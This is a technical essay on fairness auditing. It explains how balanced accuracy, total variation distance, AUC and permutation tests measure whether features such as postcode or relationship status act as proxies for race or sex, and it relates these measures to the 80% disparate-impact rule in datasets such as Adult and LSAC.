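Suppose the adversary's only input is whether a borrower lives in a certain postcode, where 60% of B and 7% of A live. In the test set of 1,000, that means 60 members of B and 63 members of A. A borrower from this postcode has a 49% probability of belonging to B, compared with about 5% for a borrower from elsewhere. A well-trained adversary will estimate both probabilities correctly, but by default most programs assign a person to B only if the estimated probability is above 50%. The adversary therefore assigns everyone to A, with an accuracy of 0.90 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50, even though it estimates that borrowers from the postcode are about ten times as likely to belong to B as borrowers from elsewhere.

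In general, if B's share of the records is π, an adversary that maximizes accuracy will assign a record to B only if records like it are more than (1 − π)/π times as common in B as in A. For a group that makes up 10% of the file, the ratio has to exceed nine. The postcode's ratio is 60/7, or about 8.6, so the adversary assigns its records to A. An accuracy close to the majority-class rate therefore doesn't rule out strong proxies.

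The experimenter can solve this by lowering the threshold from 50% to π, B's overall share. A borrower's probability of belonging to B is higher than π exactly when records like theirs are more common in B than in A. If the estimated probabilities are right, no other threshold gives a higher balanced accuracy. With a threshold of 10%, the adversary assigns everyone in the postcode to B, and its balanced accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.765 without further training. Weighting the groups equally during training, as Feldman and colleagues did, has much the same effect.

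If the estimated probabilities are unreliable, the experimenter can search for a good threshold on the training records. *Dikaios* (2022) describes the need for this in a related setting, where an attacker tries to infer race or sex from another model's predictions. In its census data, the predictions differed visibly by race and sex, even though the model was trained without either attribute. The default threshold did not yield correct inferences because the groups differed in size, so *Dikaios* designs its attacks to correct for the imbalance.

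### The link to total variation distance

Balunović and colleagues' limit of (1 + Δ)/2 on any adversary's accuracy, where Δ is the total variation distance, assumes that the groups have equal weight. Balanced accuracy gives them equal weight by construction, so the same limit applies to it however unequal the groups are. The proof is short. Any yes-or-no adversary divides the possible records into a set R that it assigns to B and a remainder that it assigns to A. Write P<sub>B</sub>(R) for the share of B's members whose records lie in R, and P<sub>A</sub>(R) for the corresponding share of A's members. Then r<sub>B</sub> = P<sub>B</sub>(R) and r<sub>A</sub> = 1 − P<sub>A</sub>(R), so

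$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1+P_B(R)-P_A(R)}{2}.$$

The best adversary chooses the R that makes the difference P<sub>B</sub>(R) − P<sub>A</sub>(R) as large as possible. The largest such difference is, by definition, the total variation distance Δ between the groups. Hence

$$\text{best balanced accuracy}=\frac{1+\Delta}{2},\qquad \text{lowest BER}=\frac{1-\Delta}{2}.$$

del Barrio and colleagues state the result in the second form. It covers all possible classifiers, so a restricted class such as linear models may fall short of the limit. If the groups have identical data, Δ is 0 and nobody can beat 0.5. If no record could come from both groups, Δ is 1 and a perfect adversary exists.

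In the earlier example of the lender with two postcodes, the protected group makes up 30% of borrowers. Two thirds of the group live in the first postcode, as do 43% of other borrowers, so Δ is about 0.24 and the best balanced accuracy is about 0.62. An adversary reaches this by assigning everyone in the first postcode to the group. Its ordinary accuracy is then only 0.60, while always guessing "not a member" gets 0.70. Choosing between these rules by ordinary accuracy would therefore mean discarding the one that uses the postcode.

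The formula also gives a lower bound on the distance Δ. If an adversary reaches a balanced accuracy of b on new records, Δ is at least 2b − 1, apart from sampling error. The adversary's score of 0.765 therefore implies that Δ is at least 0.53.

In *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020) describe groups of equal size as the most difficult case for estimating S. This is true for accuracy, since guessing the same group for every record is then right only half the time. When the groups differ in size, always guessing the larger one gives an accuracy above 0.5, but its balanced accuracy is still 0.5. A balanced accuracy of 0.62 can therefore look unimpressive to someone used to accuracies of 0.90, even though the two figures have different baselines.

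### What AUC adds and leaves out

Most adversaries estimate each person's probability of belonging to B before they make a yes-or-no prediction. AUC is the share of pairs, each with one member of A and one of B, in which the member of B gets the higher probability, with ties counting as half. *Reranking Individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) recommends AUC for comparing models because it doesn't depend on the prediction threshold or the relative size of the groups.

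Their results show how much the threshold can matter. They trained a neural network to predict high income in Adult, then applied three methods that adjust a model's decisions after training. The network's accuracy was 0.806, and the adjustments reduced it to 0.793, 0.770 and 0.728. The AUC stayed at 0.843 because none of the three changed the ranking. A fourth method, which altered the data before training, produced a model that predicted high income for only 0.5% of people. Its accuracy was still 0.766, compared with 0.761 for predicting low income for everybody, but its AUC was 0.623.

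AUC and balanced accuracy are on the same scale but are not interchangeable. For an adversary that gives only yes-or-no answers, they are equal. Otherwise AUC can be higher, because it also counts differences in ranking among people on the same side of the threshold. If the total variation distance is Δ, the AUC of the best possible ranking satisfies

$$\frac{1+\Delta}{2}\ \le\ \text{AUC}\ \le\ 1-\frac{(1-\Delta)^2}{2}.$$

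With Δ = 0.40, the best balanced accuracy is 0.70, and the best AUC is between 0.70 and 0.82. If one team reports an AUC of 0.80 and another a balanced accuracy of 0.70, they may have found equally strong proxies.

Like balanced accuracy, AUC does not measure how often the adversary is right when it assigns someone to a rare group. A reviewer of the paper by Lahoti and colleagues called their claim that AUC is robust to imbalance "a bit strong" for a similar reason, and pointed to the view that precision-recall curves are more informative when the imbalance is severe. Precision is the proportion of people assigned to a group who belong to it, and recall is the proportion of the group that the adversary finds. The adversary that recognised 80% of each group among 10,000 borrowers has 80% recall and 4% precision for the rare group.

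AUC also averages over all pairs of people, so it can stay near 0.5 when the features identify a few members of a group with certainty but carry no information about the rest.

Balanced accuracy and AUC are suited to testing whether the columns contain information about S, while precision is more relevant to whether someone could pick out individual members. Ordinary accuracy is poorly suited to either purpose when the groups differ much in size.

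### Confidence intervals

The two rates in balanced accuracy come from separate groups of people, so their sampling errors are independent. With n<sub>A</sub> and n<sub>B</sub> people from each group in the test set, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\text{balanced accuracy}\ \pm\ 1.96\times\frac12\sqrt{\frac{r_A(1-r_A)}{n_A}+\frac{r_B(1-r_B)}{n_B}}.$$

The adversary that recognised 93% of the 900 people in A and 60% of the 100 in B has a margin of 0.049, so its interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.81. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Adding 8,100 more members of A would barely change the margin, but adding 300 more members of B would cut it roughly in half. A dataset with tens of thousands of rows can therefore give an imprecise score if few of them belong to the smaller group.

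The formula is unreliable when a group has only a few dozen people or when a rate is close to 0 or 1. The bootstrap is an alternative that also works for AUC. The experimenter draws, say, 2,000 new test sets from the original one, picking people at random with replacement and keeping the number from each group fixed. The interval covers the middle 95% of the adversary's scores on these sets. If people have several records each, the experimenter should draw people rather than records, because one person's records tend to resemble each other. Very small groups remain a problem because resampling cannot add variety that the original sample lacks.

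Both methods treat the adversary as fixed and measure only the variation that comes from which records are in the test set. A different random split would also have produced a slightly different adversary. Repeating the split and the training shows how much the score varies when both change. However, the splits share most of their records, so the scores are not independent, and dividing the standard deviation of ten scores by the square root of ten understates the uncertainty.

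### Testing against chance

Rerunning the whole procedure many times with S shuffled among the records is called a permutation test. It yields a p-value, an estimate of how often a score as high as the observed one would occur by chance. If k of m shuffled runs score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{k+1}{m+1}.$$

Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator counts the real arrangement as one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be zero. If 4 of 999 shuffled runs match or beat the real score, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

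The shuffled runs also give the right baseline for whatever score the experimenter uses. Their balanced accuracy and AUC centre on 0.5. In a file that is 90% group A, their plain accuracy comes out close to 0.90 if the adversary learns to always guess A. Comparing an accuracy of 0.90 with 0.50 would wrongly suggest that such an adversary can tell the groups apart.

To save compute, the experimenter can keep the trained adversary and shuffle S only in the test set. This is valid if they finalized the adversary without looking at the test records. If a person has several records, all of them should receive the same shuffled value.

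Shuffling can also help separate the contribution of the features from that of the label. Suppose the adversary receives both X and Y, and the groups have different repayment rates. Shuffling S across the whole file breaks its connection with both inputs, so a low p-value could reflect the label alone. Shuffling S separately among borrowers who repaid and among those who defaulted instead preserves the connection between group and repayment. The adversary will then beat the shuffled runs consistently only if the features provide information about S that the label doesn't.

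A small effect can have a low p-value. Suppose a test set has 100,000 people from each group and the adversary recognises 51% of each. Its balanced accuracy is 0.51, with a margin of error of about 0.002, which practically rules out chance. But this shows only that the total variation distance between the groups is at least 0.02. Out of every 100 people in each group, the adversary assigns 51 from B and 49 from A to B. If no other adversary can do much better, a model that uses these columns can't treat the groups very differently on average, though a few people could still be easy to identify.

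A result that is not statistically significant does not prove that the groups cannot be identified. A balanced accuracy of 0.55 with a margin of error of 0.08 is compatible with chance, but also with 0.63, which is slightly more than the best possible score in the two-postcode example. The experimenter should decide before the test how large a score would matter, and check afterwards whether the whole interval lies above or below that value.

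### The Adult and LSAC scores compared with guessing

Lahoti and colleagues gave no majority-class rates for their test, and none of the three published reviews of their paper compares the scores with guessing. The comparison here is original and combines their accuracies with group shares from other publications, mainly the survey by Le Quy and colleagues. The shares are approximate because the dataset versions differ.

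The majority-class rate for race depends on how race is coded. Lahoti and colleagues' list of groups suggests that they kept only White and Black people, but the table below also covers comparisons of one group with everyone else. For Adult, *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) gives rounded shares of 85% White, 10% Black and 5% other. The White share among White and Black people only is therefore 85/95, or about 0.895.

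The accuracy and the group shares also limit the possible values of the balanced accuracy. Suppose the adversary misclassifies a share e of all records. If all the errors fall on a group that makes up a share q of the records, that group's error rate is e/q and the BER is e/(2q). Balanced accuracy is therefore lowest if all the errors fall on the smaller group and highest if they all fall on the larger one.

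| Dataset and attribute | Coding | Accuracy in Lahoti and colleagues | Majority-class rate | Possible balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Male or female | 0.84 | 0.669 | 0.76 to 0.88 |
| Adult, race | White or Black only | 0.90 | 0.895 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| Adult, race | White or anyone else | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.64 to 0.94 |
| Adult, race | Black or anyone else | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.94 |
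| LSAC, sex | Male or female | 0.58 | 0.561 | 0.52 to 0.63 |
| LSAC, race | White or anyone else | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.81 to 0.96 |

The adversary predicted sex correctly for 84% of people in Adult. Always guessing "male" would be right for 66.9%, so the adversary avoided about half of the errors that guessing would make. Its balanced accuracy was at least about 0.76. In the survey's data, about 31% of men and 11% of women earned more than $50,000, a difference of 20 percentage points, so an adversary that used only the label could reach a balanced accuracy of 0.60 at most. Other columns must therefore have contributed, most likely "relationship".

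The adversary's accuracy of 0.90 for race is the higher of the two scores for Adult, but the less informative. If the groups were White and Black only, it is about half a percentage point better than always guessing the larger group, and rounding in the published shares could explain that entire difference. It is four points better if the comparison was between White people and everyone else, and no better if it was between Black people and everyone else. The adversary may have recognised almost no Black people or almost all of them. Lahoti and colleagues took the score as evidence of a significant correlation between race and the other data. That correlation may well exist, but an accuracy of 0.90 doesn't show it.

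In the law school data, the adversary predicts sex about two percentage points more accurately than guessing. If the test used 30% of the 27,479 records, as the other experiments did, the margin of error on the accuracy is about one point, and the gain, though small, is probably not due to chance. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at most, and if most of the errors were on women, it was close to 0.52. Grades, test scores, family income and bar results seem to be weak predictors of a student's sex in a linear model.

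The score for race in the law school data is the hardest of the four to judge, because Le Quy and colleagues' survey does not separate Black students from the rest of the 16% who are not White. If the adversary had to distinguish White students from everyone else, the majority-class rate would be 0.84, and a score of 0.94 would be a gain of ten points. If it had to distinguish White from Black students, and Black students made up about 5.4% of the full file (roughly a third of the non-White students), always guessing White would also score 0.94. If it had to distinguish Black students from everyone else, always guessing the majority would match the adversary at a Black share of 6%. The gain could therefore be anywhere from nothing to ten points.

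The bar results are better evidence that race is connected with the other data. In the survey's version, white and non-white students' pass rates differ by about 20 percentage points, so an adversary that labeled everyone who failed as non-white would have a balanced accuracy of 0.60. Its ordinary accuracy would be 0.82, two percentage points lower than that of labeling every student white.

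## What predictability implies for disparate impact

A lender may be less concerned that someone could guess its borrowers' race than that its lending rule will turn down one group far more often than another. The two concerns are connected because, if no model can predict S from the features X, no rule that decides from X alone can treat the groups very differently. Feldman and colleagues formalized this idea in 2014, six years before Lahoti and colleagues used a similar test for another purpose. How much the test can guarantee depends on whether "very differently" refers to the ratio of the groups' selection rates or the difference between them.

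### From a decision rule to a guess about the group

Feldman and colleagues started from American employment law. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled that a company had acted illegally by hiring based on intelligence test scores and high school diplomas, which both correlated with race, even though the company did not explicitly decide by race. The doctrine of disparate impact grew out of that ruling.

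The usual test for disparate impact is the 80% rule, which del Barrio and colleagues trace to a California employment commission in 1971 and which the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission later recommended. Under this test, a decision rule that selects a fraction *a* of the majority group A and a fraction *b* of the minority group B has disparate impact if *b/a* is 0.8 or less. A low ratio is not automatically illegal, because an employer can argue business necessity.

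In the paper's scenario, Alice runs a secret algorithm that decides whom to hire, and Bob has to check it for disparate impact without seeing it. Alice says she uses only the features. Bob has a dataset that includes S, and he tries to predict S from the features. If he can't, Alice's algorithm can't separate the groups either. (The paper's X is the protected attribute S, its Y is the features X, and its C is the decision.)

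The proof turns Alice's decisions into guesses about group membership. Bob assigns everyone she selects to A and everyone she rejects to B. He is wrong about the members of A she rejects, a share of 1 − a, and about the members of B she selects, a share of b. The balanced error rate, which averages the two, is therefore

$$\text{BER}=\frac{(1-a)+b}{2}=\frac{1+b-a}{2}.$$

If Alice's rule has disparate impact, a is at least b/0.8, or 1.25b. Substituting this gives

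$$\text{BER}\ \le\ \frac{1+b-1.25b}{2}=\frac12-\frac b8.$$

If a lender approves 30% of group B and breaks the 80% rule, it approves at least 37.5% of group A. Its decisions alone then predict the group with a BER of at most 0.4625. So if every predictor of S from X has a BER above 0.4625, no rule using X that approves 30% of B can break the 80% rule.

In the earlier two-postcode example, a lender that serves only the second postcode can approve a third of the protected group and 57% of everyone else, a ratio of 0.58. When used to predict group membership, these decisions have a BER of 0.38, well below the threshold of 0.458 for b = 1/3.

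The argument also works in the other direction, because the lender could use any adversary that relies only on X as a decision rule, approving exactly the people it assigns to A. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) shows that if the adversary's BER is ε or less, the ratio for this rule is at most 2ε. So if an adversary has a BER of 0.4 or less, meaning a balanced accuracy of at least 0.6, some rule based on X would break the 80% rule.

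Suppose the adversary that recognised 93% of A and 60% of B used only X. A lending rule that approved everyone it classified as A would approve 93% of A and 40% of B, for a ratio of 0.43. The columns in X make such a rule possible, although a lender interested in repayment has no reason to adopt it.

The same conversion does not work for the scores that Lahoti and colleagues reported, because their adversary also received the label, which isn't known when a decision is made. A lender, for example, doesn't know whether a new applicant will repay.

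### The certification procedure and its results

Feldman and colleagues turned the theorem into a procedure for certifying a dataset:

1. Train a model to predict S from the features with the lowest possible BER.
2. Estimate b from the data and calculate the threshold 1/2 − b/8.
3. If the model's BER is above the threshold, declare the dataset free of disparate impact.

In Adult, for example, about 11% of women have a high income. Using this as the estimate of b gives a threshold of 0.486, so the dataset passes only if the best predictor of sex has a balanced accuracy below 0.514.

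The experiments tested the procedure on three datasets: the firefighters' promotion exams (known as Ricci, after a Supreme Court case), German Credit and Adult. The protected attribute S was race, age and sex, respectively. Each dataset had 21 versions that revealed S to different degrees: the original and 20 made by applying two "repair" methods at ten strengths each.

A repair moves people at the same rank within their own groups towards a common value. In the paper's invented example, a man at the 95th percentile of men has a test score of 500, and a woman at the 95th percentile of women has 750. After full repair, both have 625.

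Feldman and colleagues used logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a simple Bayesian classifier to predict S from the features, and the same three kinds of model to predict the favourable outcome, such as good credit. They calculated the ratio of the groups' selection rates from the outcome predictions and plotted it against the BER for S.

If the theorem and the estimate of b are right, every version with a BER above the threshold should have a ratio above 0.8. One sentence in the paper has this reversed, but the proof and the caption to the charts match the version given here. The results fit this prediction except for a few points very close to the line, which Feldman and colleagues attribute to error in the estimate of b.

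Some versions fell below the threshold even though a particular model had a ratio above 0.8. This is consistent with the theorem, since a certificate has to cover every rule, not only the one in use. Each version below the threshold also had at least one model with a ratio close to or below 0.8.

As the repair of the Adult dataset grew stronger, the Bayesian classifier's BER for sex reached 0.5 and stayed there, while the disparate impact ratio for its income predictions kept improving. Feldman and colleagues explain that BER cannot rise above 0.5, whereas the ratio still can. But a ratio other than 1 means that the income predictions carry some information about sex. Unless the remaining differences were sampling error, the classifier predicting sex was missing information that was still in the data.

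The experiments are a limited check in two other ways. All three models were simple, so the charts don't show what a stronger decision model could have done with data that had passed a test using a simple adversary. The Ricci test set also had only about 39 people, which gives a margin of error of about 0.16 on a BER near 0.5. The threshold is never more than 0.125 below 0.5, so a certificate for that dataset could easily be due to chance.

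### Why one threshold cannot cover every rule

A model can select two groups at very different rates even when its decisions barely predict group membership. del Barrio and colleagues trained two models to predict high income in Adult from five numerical columns: age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. Neither model used sex as an input. Logistic regression selected women at 0.496 times the rate for men, and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) at 0.484 times. Both ratios are well below the 0.8 required by the 80% rule. Yet if a model with a ratio of 0.5 selects 10% of women and 20% of men, its decisions predict sex with a BER of 0.45, which is a balanced accuracy of only 0.55.

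The lower the selection rates, the closer the BER can be to chance. Menon and Williamson therefore objected that disparate impact does not imply a low BER. If a rule selects 2% of A and 1% of B, the ratio of selection rates is 0.5, but the BER is (1 + 0.01 − 0.02)/2 = 0.495. Their proof uses a rule that selects nobody, which has a BER of exactly 0.5 but an undefined ratio (0/0), so a rule with small positive rates is a better counterexample.

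Feldman and colleagues had acknowledged that as b approaches zero, "the bound becomes vacuous", because the threshold approaches 0.5, which any classifier can achieve by guessing. They suggested that a company could exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants whom it does not intend to hire. Doing so would lower b and weaken the theorem's guarantee, but it would also lower the ratio b/a, so an auditor who could count the company's decisions would see the disparity more easily.

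The value of b depends on the decision rule, so a dataset has no single b. The theorem in the 2014 paper describes a dataset that "admits disparate impact", as if one value of b applied to all rules. The version that del Barrio and colleagues prove defines b separately for each rule. A value estimated from the recorded outcomes may be far from the selection rate of a rule that someone adopts later.

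Suppose 2% of A and 1% of B hold a certain licence, and the groups' data are otherwise identical. The best adversary has a BER of 0.495. If 30% of B had favourable outcomes in the past, the threshold is 0.4625, so the dataset passes. An employer who then hires only the licence holders selects B at half the rate of A.

The procedure can also fail a dataset unnecessarily. Suppose the only feature is a yes-or-no column, with "yes" for 68% of A and 60% of B. Selecting everyone with "yes" selects B at 0.60/0.68 = 0.88 times the rate for A, and no selection rule can make that ratio lower, because "no" is more common in B. The best adversary's BER is 0.46, just under 0.4625, so the dataset fails even though no selection rule could violate the 80% rule against B.

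A certificate is still meaningful if it specifies a minimum selection rate. The threshold falls as b rises, so a dataset that passes with b = 0.3 is safe for every rule that selects at least 30% of B, provided the adversary is the best possible. Feldman and colleagues similarly recommend using the low end of the range when b is uncertain. However, low selection rates require very precise tests. The last column of this table shows roughly how many test records are needed from each group for the 95% interval to stay on the safe side of the threshold, if the adversary's balanced accuracy is exactly 0.50.

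| Minimum share of B selected | BER must exceed | Balanced accuracy must be below | Test records per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.400 | 0.600 | 50 |
| 30% | 0.4625 | 0.5375 | 340 |
| 10% | 0.4875 | 0.5125 | 3,100 |
| 1% | 0.49875 | 0.50125 | 307,000 |

Menon and Williamson proposed replacing the BER with an error measure whose threshold does not depend on the rule. For a ratio of 0.8, it gives errors on A a weight of 4/9 and errors on B a weight of 5/9. A rule satisfies the 80% standard exactly when

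$$\tfrac49(1-a)+\tfrac59\,b\ \ge\ \tfrac49,$$

which simplifies to b ≥ 0.8a. The rule that selects 2% of A and 1% of B scores 0.441, below 4/9 (about 0.444), so the new measure catches it.

A test of this on German Credit used models trained to predict whether a person was over 25, with varying amounts of random error added to the training labels. For every model, the ratio and the new measure gave the same result on whether it met the standard. The two conditions are algebraically identical, so this confirms the formula but doesn't show how well the method would certify a dataset.

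Certifying every rule remains hard with this measure. A rule that selects nobody scores 4/9, so the dataset passes only if no rule scores lower. For that to hold, every kind of record must be at least 0.8 times as common in B as in A. One rare licence is enough to violate this condition, and a sample may contain too few licence holders to show the violation.

### A limit on the difference in selection rates

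The difference a − b is easier to bound than the ratio. Being selected is an event with probability a in one group and b in the other, and no event's probability can differ between the groups by more than the total variation distance Δ. Hence, for every rule based on X,

$$a-b\ \le\ \Delta.$$

Here a single number, Δ, limits all rules, whatever their selection rates. If Δ is 0.05, no rule can select the groups at rates more than five percentage points apart. In the two-postcode example, Δ is 0.24, and lending only in the second postcode reaches that limit. The value of b no longer matters because the formula for the BER can be rearranged as a − b = 1 − 2 × BER, which has no separate term for b.

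A small difference can still be a large ratio. With Δ = 0.05, a rule might select 55% of A and 50% of B, for a ratio of 0.91, or 10% of A and 5% of B, for a ratio of 0.50. del Barrio and colleagues give a formula that connects the two measures:

$$\frac ba\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1+\Delta/b}.$$

Both examples reach this limit exactly. A small Δ is reassuring for a lender that approves half of all applicants, but much less so for an employer who hires one in fifty. As del Barrio and colleagues note in their 2020 review, both measures guarantee equal treatment by every rule only when Δ is zero.

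*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) applies the bound on differences to a company that sells data. Some buyers may want to discriminate, while others care only about accurate predictions. If the seller knows the largest gap that a buyer trying to discriminate could produce, it knows that the other buyers can't produce a larger one.

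Madras and colleagues extended the result to people with the same outcome. For example, a lender might accept different approval rates overall but want equal rates among applicants who would repay. The largest possible gap among those applicants is the total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions. An adversary trained only on people with that outcome, like those Zhao and colleagues use, can estimate this distance. Together, the distance among people who repay and the distance among people who default limit how much a rule's error rates can differ between groups.

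### What an adversary can and cannot certify

If an adversary has a balanced accuracy of 0.62 on new records, Δ is at least 0.24, apart from sampling error. Some rule based on the same columns, such as the adversary itself, can therefore select the groups at rates 24 percentage points apart. This doesn't show whether the lender's own model produces a similar gap.

A better adversary might separate the groups further, so the score does not show that 24 points is the maximum. The reliability of a certificate therefore depends on how good the adversary is.

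The test can miss severe disparate impact, for example when the protected group is made up of nurses in postcode A and drivers in postcode B. Each column has the same distribution inside and outside this group, so all three classifiers that Feldman and colleagues used would have a BER of about 0.5, and the dataset would pass for any reasonable value of b. Yet a decision tree of depth two could reject every member of the group and accept everyone else. Repair would not help, because it adjusts each column separately and would leave these columns unchanged.

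A certificate needs an upper limit on Δ, which *FARE* calculates after sorting the records into a few cells. The best adversary assigns each cell as a whole to one group. Let p<sub>i</sub> be cell i's share of all records, q<sub>i</sub> the protected group's share of that cell, and q the group's share of the whole dataset. Then

$$\text{best balanced accuracy}=\sum_i p_i\,\max\left(\frac{q_i}{2q},\ \frac{1-q_i}{2(1-q)}\right).$$

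In the two-postcode example, each cell holds half the records, and the group makes up 40% of the first cell, 20% of the second and 30% overall. The larger terms are 0.40/0.60 = 0.667 and 0.80/1.40 = 0.571. Their average is 0.62, as before.

In practice these shares come from a sample, so *FARE* replaces each with a cautious estimate. It first calculates confidence limits for the groups' overall shares. It then uses separate records to find the most uneven plausible split between the groups in each cell. Finally, it averages the cell limits over a third set of records and adds an allowance for sampling error. It divides a total error probability of 5% among these steps.

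*FARE* tested one such certificate on a health dataset with age as the protected attribute. A neural network trained on the cells had a gap of 26.2 percentage points, and the certified limit was 39.1. *FARE* then trained 24 other models on the same cells, half of them to maximize the gap. Some had gaps above 26.2 points, but all stayed below 39.1.

The two figures differ because one also covers models that nobody has tried, and larger samples narrow the gap. The original columns have no such guarantee unless they form a small number of well-filled cells. With many columns, most cells would hold one person or none, and the limit would be useless. Even a limit of 39.1 points can't ensure that a model meets the 80% rule, since a model within that limit could select everyone in one group and 61% of the other.

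## Finding the proxies behind a high score

A high score on new records shows that the lender's columns contain information about race, but not which columns do. If the lender has hidden the race column and ruled out leaked columns and duplicates, a score well above chance means that the adversary found a pattern that holds across borrowers, because an adversary that had only memorised its training records would do no better than chance on new ones. The pattern can involve one feature, several features together, or the label. Running the adversary without the label shows how much the features contribute. The lender then has to trace that contribution to particular features.

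### Simple and complex proxies

Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, distinguish proxies that consist of one feature from complex proxies, which combine several. Their example of a complex proxy is a person's age combined with attendance at a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Once enough women have graduated, neither attendance nor age alone reveals much about a person's sex, but everyone who attended the school and is above a certain age is male. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives names on a CV as an example of a single revealing feature, and browsing history as an example of a revealing combination.

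The "relationship" column in Adult is a simple proxy for sex. Weerts and colleagues counted the women and men with each value:

| Relationship | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 |
| Not in family | 5,870 | 6,713 |
| Own child | 3,376 | 4,205 |
| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 |
| Other relative | 689 | 817 |

The values "Husband" and "Wife" cover 45% of the people in the file, and guessing sex from them is wrong for only four of those people. The column is much less useful for guessing the sex of everyone else, of whom 52% are women.

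These counts imply that an adversary using only this column could predict sex with an accuracy of at most 0.77, compared with 0.67 for always guessing "male". The adversary that Lahoti and colleagues trained reached 0.84 on a slightly different version of the file, so it probably drew on other columns too. The best rule for balanced accuracy using only this column predicts "male" for husbands and "female" for everyone else, and it scores 0.80.

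As a first screen, Weerts and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one column reduces uncertainty about another. Their scale runs from 0 for independent columns to 1 for interchangeable ones. "Relationship" scored 0.271 for sex, ahead of marital status (0.112) and occupation (0.099). It reveals the sex of nearly half the people almost perfectly, but its score is well below 1 because the measure also averages over the other half.

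### Testing columns singly, by removal and in sets

To look for simple proxies, the experimenter can train a separate adversary on each feature, using the same split and measure as the full test. This misses complex proxies, which are combinations of features, such as postcode and occupation in the example of the nurses and drivers.

In removal and retraining, the experimenter deletes one feature, trains a new adversary on the rest, and records how far the score falls. Deleting either postcode or occupation lowers the score for the nurses and drivers from 1.00 to 0.50. Retraining is necessary because a new adversary may find a substitute for the missing feature, while blanking out a column in an already trained adversary shows only what that adversary relied on.

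Substitutes also limit what removal can show. If a file records each borrower's postcode in two columns, deleting either leaves the score unchanged, although both are proxies. In Adult, an experimenter who deleted "relationship" would still have marital status. The two procedures are therefore more informative together:

| Score on its own | Fall in score after removal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
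| High | Large | A proxy that no other feature can replace |
| High | Small | A proxy with substitutes among the other features |
| Near chance | Large | Part of a complex proxy |
| Near chance | Small | Little information, or part of a complex proxy with substitutes |

When features can substitute for one another, only testing them in sets can show which are proxies. Testing every set is rarely possible. The 12 features of Adult form 4,095 sets, and the 49 columns of COMPAS form more than 500 trillion. The experimenter can instead test columns that belong together, such as everything derived from an address, or test every pair (66 in Adult and 1,176 in COMPAS).

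Another option is to start with the full table and repeatedly delete the feature whose removal lowers the score least, stopping when any further deletion would lower it a lot. For the nurses and drivers, this leaves postcode and occupation. Starting with no features and adding the most useful one at each step could miss this pair, because neither column raises the score without the other. The remaining features are one source of the information, and the deleted columns may contain others.

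Weerts and colleagues point out that a feature may be a proxy for only part of a group, such as men of a certain age. They suggest using search methods from data mining to find subgroups in which a feature is unusually revealing. They warn that the number of comparisons grows exponentially with the number of features and subgroups, so some features will look revealing by chance. Searching in one part of the data and confirming the result in another guards against this.

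Complex proxies also occur in real data. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) describes a model trained to predict the rate of violent crime in 1,994 American communities. S was the difference between the Black and white percentages of each community's population. The single input most closely related to S had a squared correlation of 0.73 with it, while a weighted combination of 58 of the 90 inputs reached 0.85.

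### A test for revealing regions

A feature can reveal a great deal about a few people and almost nothing about the rest. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test for such cases. Sharma works for Upstart, a US company that runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

The test divides a feature into regions. Each value of a categorical feature is a region, and a numerical feature can be cut into ranges that hold, for example, a tenth of the records each. The test then calculates the share of people in each region who belong to the group, and flags the feature if any region's share reaches

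$$T=\frac{Bp}{1-p+Bp},$$

where p is the group's share of the whole file and B is a number that sets the required strength of evidence. The formula is Bayes' rule. A value of 19 for B means that the region must be 19 times as common among members as among non-members. If the group makes up 20% of the file, the odds that a random person belongs to it are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Evidence of strength 19 raises these odds to 4.75, which corresponds to a share of 4.75/5.75, so T = 0.826.

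Sharma adjusts the threshold to the group's size because a fixed one would be harder for small groups to reach. A fixed threshold of 95% requires evidence of strength 4.75 for a group that makes up 80% of the file, 19 for one that makes up half, and 614 for one that makes up 3%, so small groups would hardly ever trigger the test.

To compare the test with other measures, Sharma generated 10,000 synthetic records in which 20% of people belonged to the group. One feature had a pocket near the middle of its range, containing a tenth of the records, where nearly everyone was a member. At the strongest setting, the highest membership rate in any region was 0.91, well above the threshold of 0.826, but the AUC was 0.52 and the correlation with membership was 0.02, about what an unrelated feature would give.

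That AUC understates what an adversary could do, because Sharma calculated it by ranking people by the feature's raw value, which can't pick out a pocket in the middle the way a decision tree can. By construction, the pocket contained about 48% of the members and 0.5% of everyone else, so a tree that assigned only the people in the pocket to the group would have an AUC of about 0.74.

Rare values are harder for any adversary to use. Another synthetic feature had the value 1 for 1% of people, nearly all of them members. The regional rate was 0.92 and the AUC was 0.51. Even the best adversary could reach an AUC of only about 0.52, because the feature gives almost no information about the other 99%.

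The regional test has the opposite weakness: it can miss a feature that carries a lot of information in total. In a third feature, membership rose steadily with the value. At one setting its AUC was 0.91, but its highest regional rate was 0.81, just under the threshold. The test would also miss the postcode where 60% of a small group and 7% of a larger one live. Members of the small group are 8.6 times as likely to live there, which is less than half the ratio the test requires, but predicting membership from that postcode alone gives a balanced accuracy of 0.765.

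Sharma's results for Adult, again with B = 19, include these values:

| Value | Group tested | Threshold | People with the value | Share in the group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship: husband | Men | 97.5% | 19,716 | 100.0% | Proxy |
| Relationship: wife | Women | 90.4% | 2,331 | 99.9% | Proxy |
| Occupation: private household service | Women | 90.4% | 242 | 94.2% | Proxy |
| Marital status: married, civilian spouse | Men | 97.5% | 22,379 | 88.9% | Pass |
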